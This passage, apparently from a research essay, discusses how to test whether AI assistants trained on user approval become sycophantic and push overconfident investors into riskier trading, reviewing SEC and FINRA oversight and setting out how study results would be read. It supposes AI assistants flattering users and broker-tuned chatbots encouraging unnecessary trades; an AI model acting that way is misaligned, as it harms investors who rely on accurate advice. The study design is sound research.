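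An AI company could score each conversation for supporting arguments, flattery and accuracy, and a broker could calculate how much risk each customer takes. A university could then join the two sets of scores using random identification numbers, so neither company would need to see the other's records. Outsiders would still need to check some of the scored conversations, with those users' permission.

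Both companies also have a stake in the results. A broker might prefer not to publish evidence that its AI connection makes customers borrow more. Researchers should publicly register their main test beforehand, as Conlon and Schwardmann did, and get written permission to publish whatever they find.

### What regulators can require

Regulators can sometimes obtain data that companies would not volunteer. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, for example, linked trading records from several apps. The US Securities and Exchange Commission considered new rules for technology that influences investors but abandoned them.

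The SEC (2023) proposed rules in July of that year for brokers and investment advisers that use predictive analytics, AI or similar tools. Firms would have had to check whether a tool put their own interests ahead of investors', and eliminate or neutralize any such conflict. The law firm Willkie notes that the proposal covered a broad range of communications with investors, which would presumably have included a broker's own chatbot. A chatbot that a broker had tuned to encourage unnecessary trades would have been an obvious target.

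The proposal would also have required firms to keep records, which the SEC's *Statement on Conflicts of Interest Related to Uses of Predictive Data Analytics* describes as records of compliance with the rules. These might have shown how a broker tested its chatbot for conflicts, but the proposal would not have given researchers access to conversations. It also applied to brokers and advisers, not to an AI company whose general-purpose assistant discusses stocks.

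Powell (2024) reports that a majority of the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended narrowing the proposal, with tighter definitions and more emphasis on disclosing conflicts, while dissenting members objected that firms should neutralize conflicts, not just disclose them. The SEC withdrew the proposal along with several others in June 2025. According to the SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), the agency does not plan to issue a final rule, and any future action would require a new proposal.

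Brokers' AI connections have revived the question. In a June 2026 letter, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other members of Congress urged the SEC to revisit the issues in the 2023 proposal. They asked whether the agency had required position limits, transaction logs or approval of trades, and whether AI developers might have to register as brokers or advisers. Of these measures, transaction logs would help researchers most, especially if they included the customer's request and the AI's answer as well as the order.

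The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, already encourages some record keeping. The law firm BLG says FINRA's 2026 oversight report advises firms to monitor the prompts and outputs of generative AI. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA also asks firms to discuss their plans for AI agents with the regulator. But Robinhood says it does not supervise, monitor or audit the outside agents its customers connect, so the most complete logs may come from brokers that run their own assistants.

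### Results for and against the claim

Researchers should decide how they will interpret the results before they see them:

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Training on approval increases agreement, confidence and risk, and the rise in risk is larger for overconfident people (d above zero) | Strong support for the claim |
| Overconfident people don't increase their risk more than others, but lose more from the increase | They are more vulnerable, though not more responsive |
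| Everyone's risk rises by about the same amount (d near zero) | Agreement increases risk, but not especially for overconfident people |
| Overconfident people react less (d below zero) | Evidence against the claim |
| Risk rises, but confidence does not | Agreement works in some other way, such as making people like the adviser |
| Risk rises equally with agreeable and critical assistants | Something else, such as convenience or the model's own optimism, is responsible |
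| Risk rises and beliefs become more accurate | The added risk may be good for users |
| Only turnover rises | The assistant encourages trading, not risk taking |

A result that is not statistically significant counts against the claim only if the study was large enough. If a study of 12,500 people estimated d at zero, the margin of error would be about 0.07 SD, which would rule out all but a small difference. With 1,500 people, the margin would be about 0.2 SD, and agreement could still affect overconfident people considerably more than others.

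A very large study could have the opposite problem and detect a difference too small to matter. If the percentage of their portfolios that people hold in stocks has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, a difference of 0.1 SD is 3 points. An overconfident investor with $100,000 would then add $3,000 more to stocks in response to the AI's agreement than a less overconfident investor with the same amount. The extra $3,000 would matter little in a broad fund, but much more if she borrowed it to buy options.
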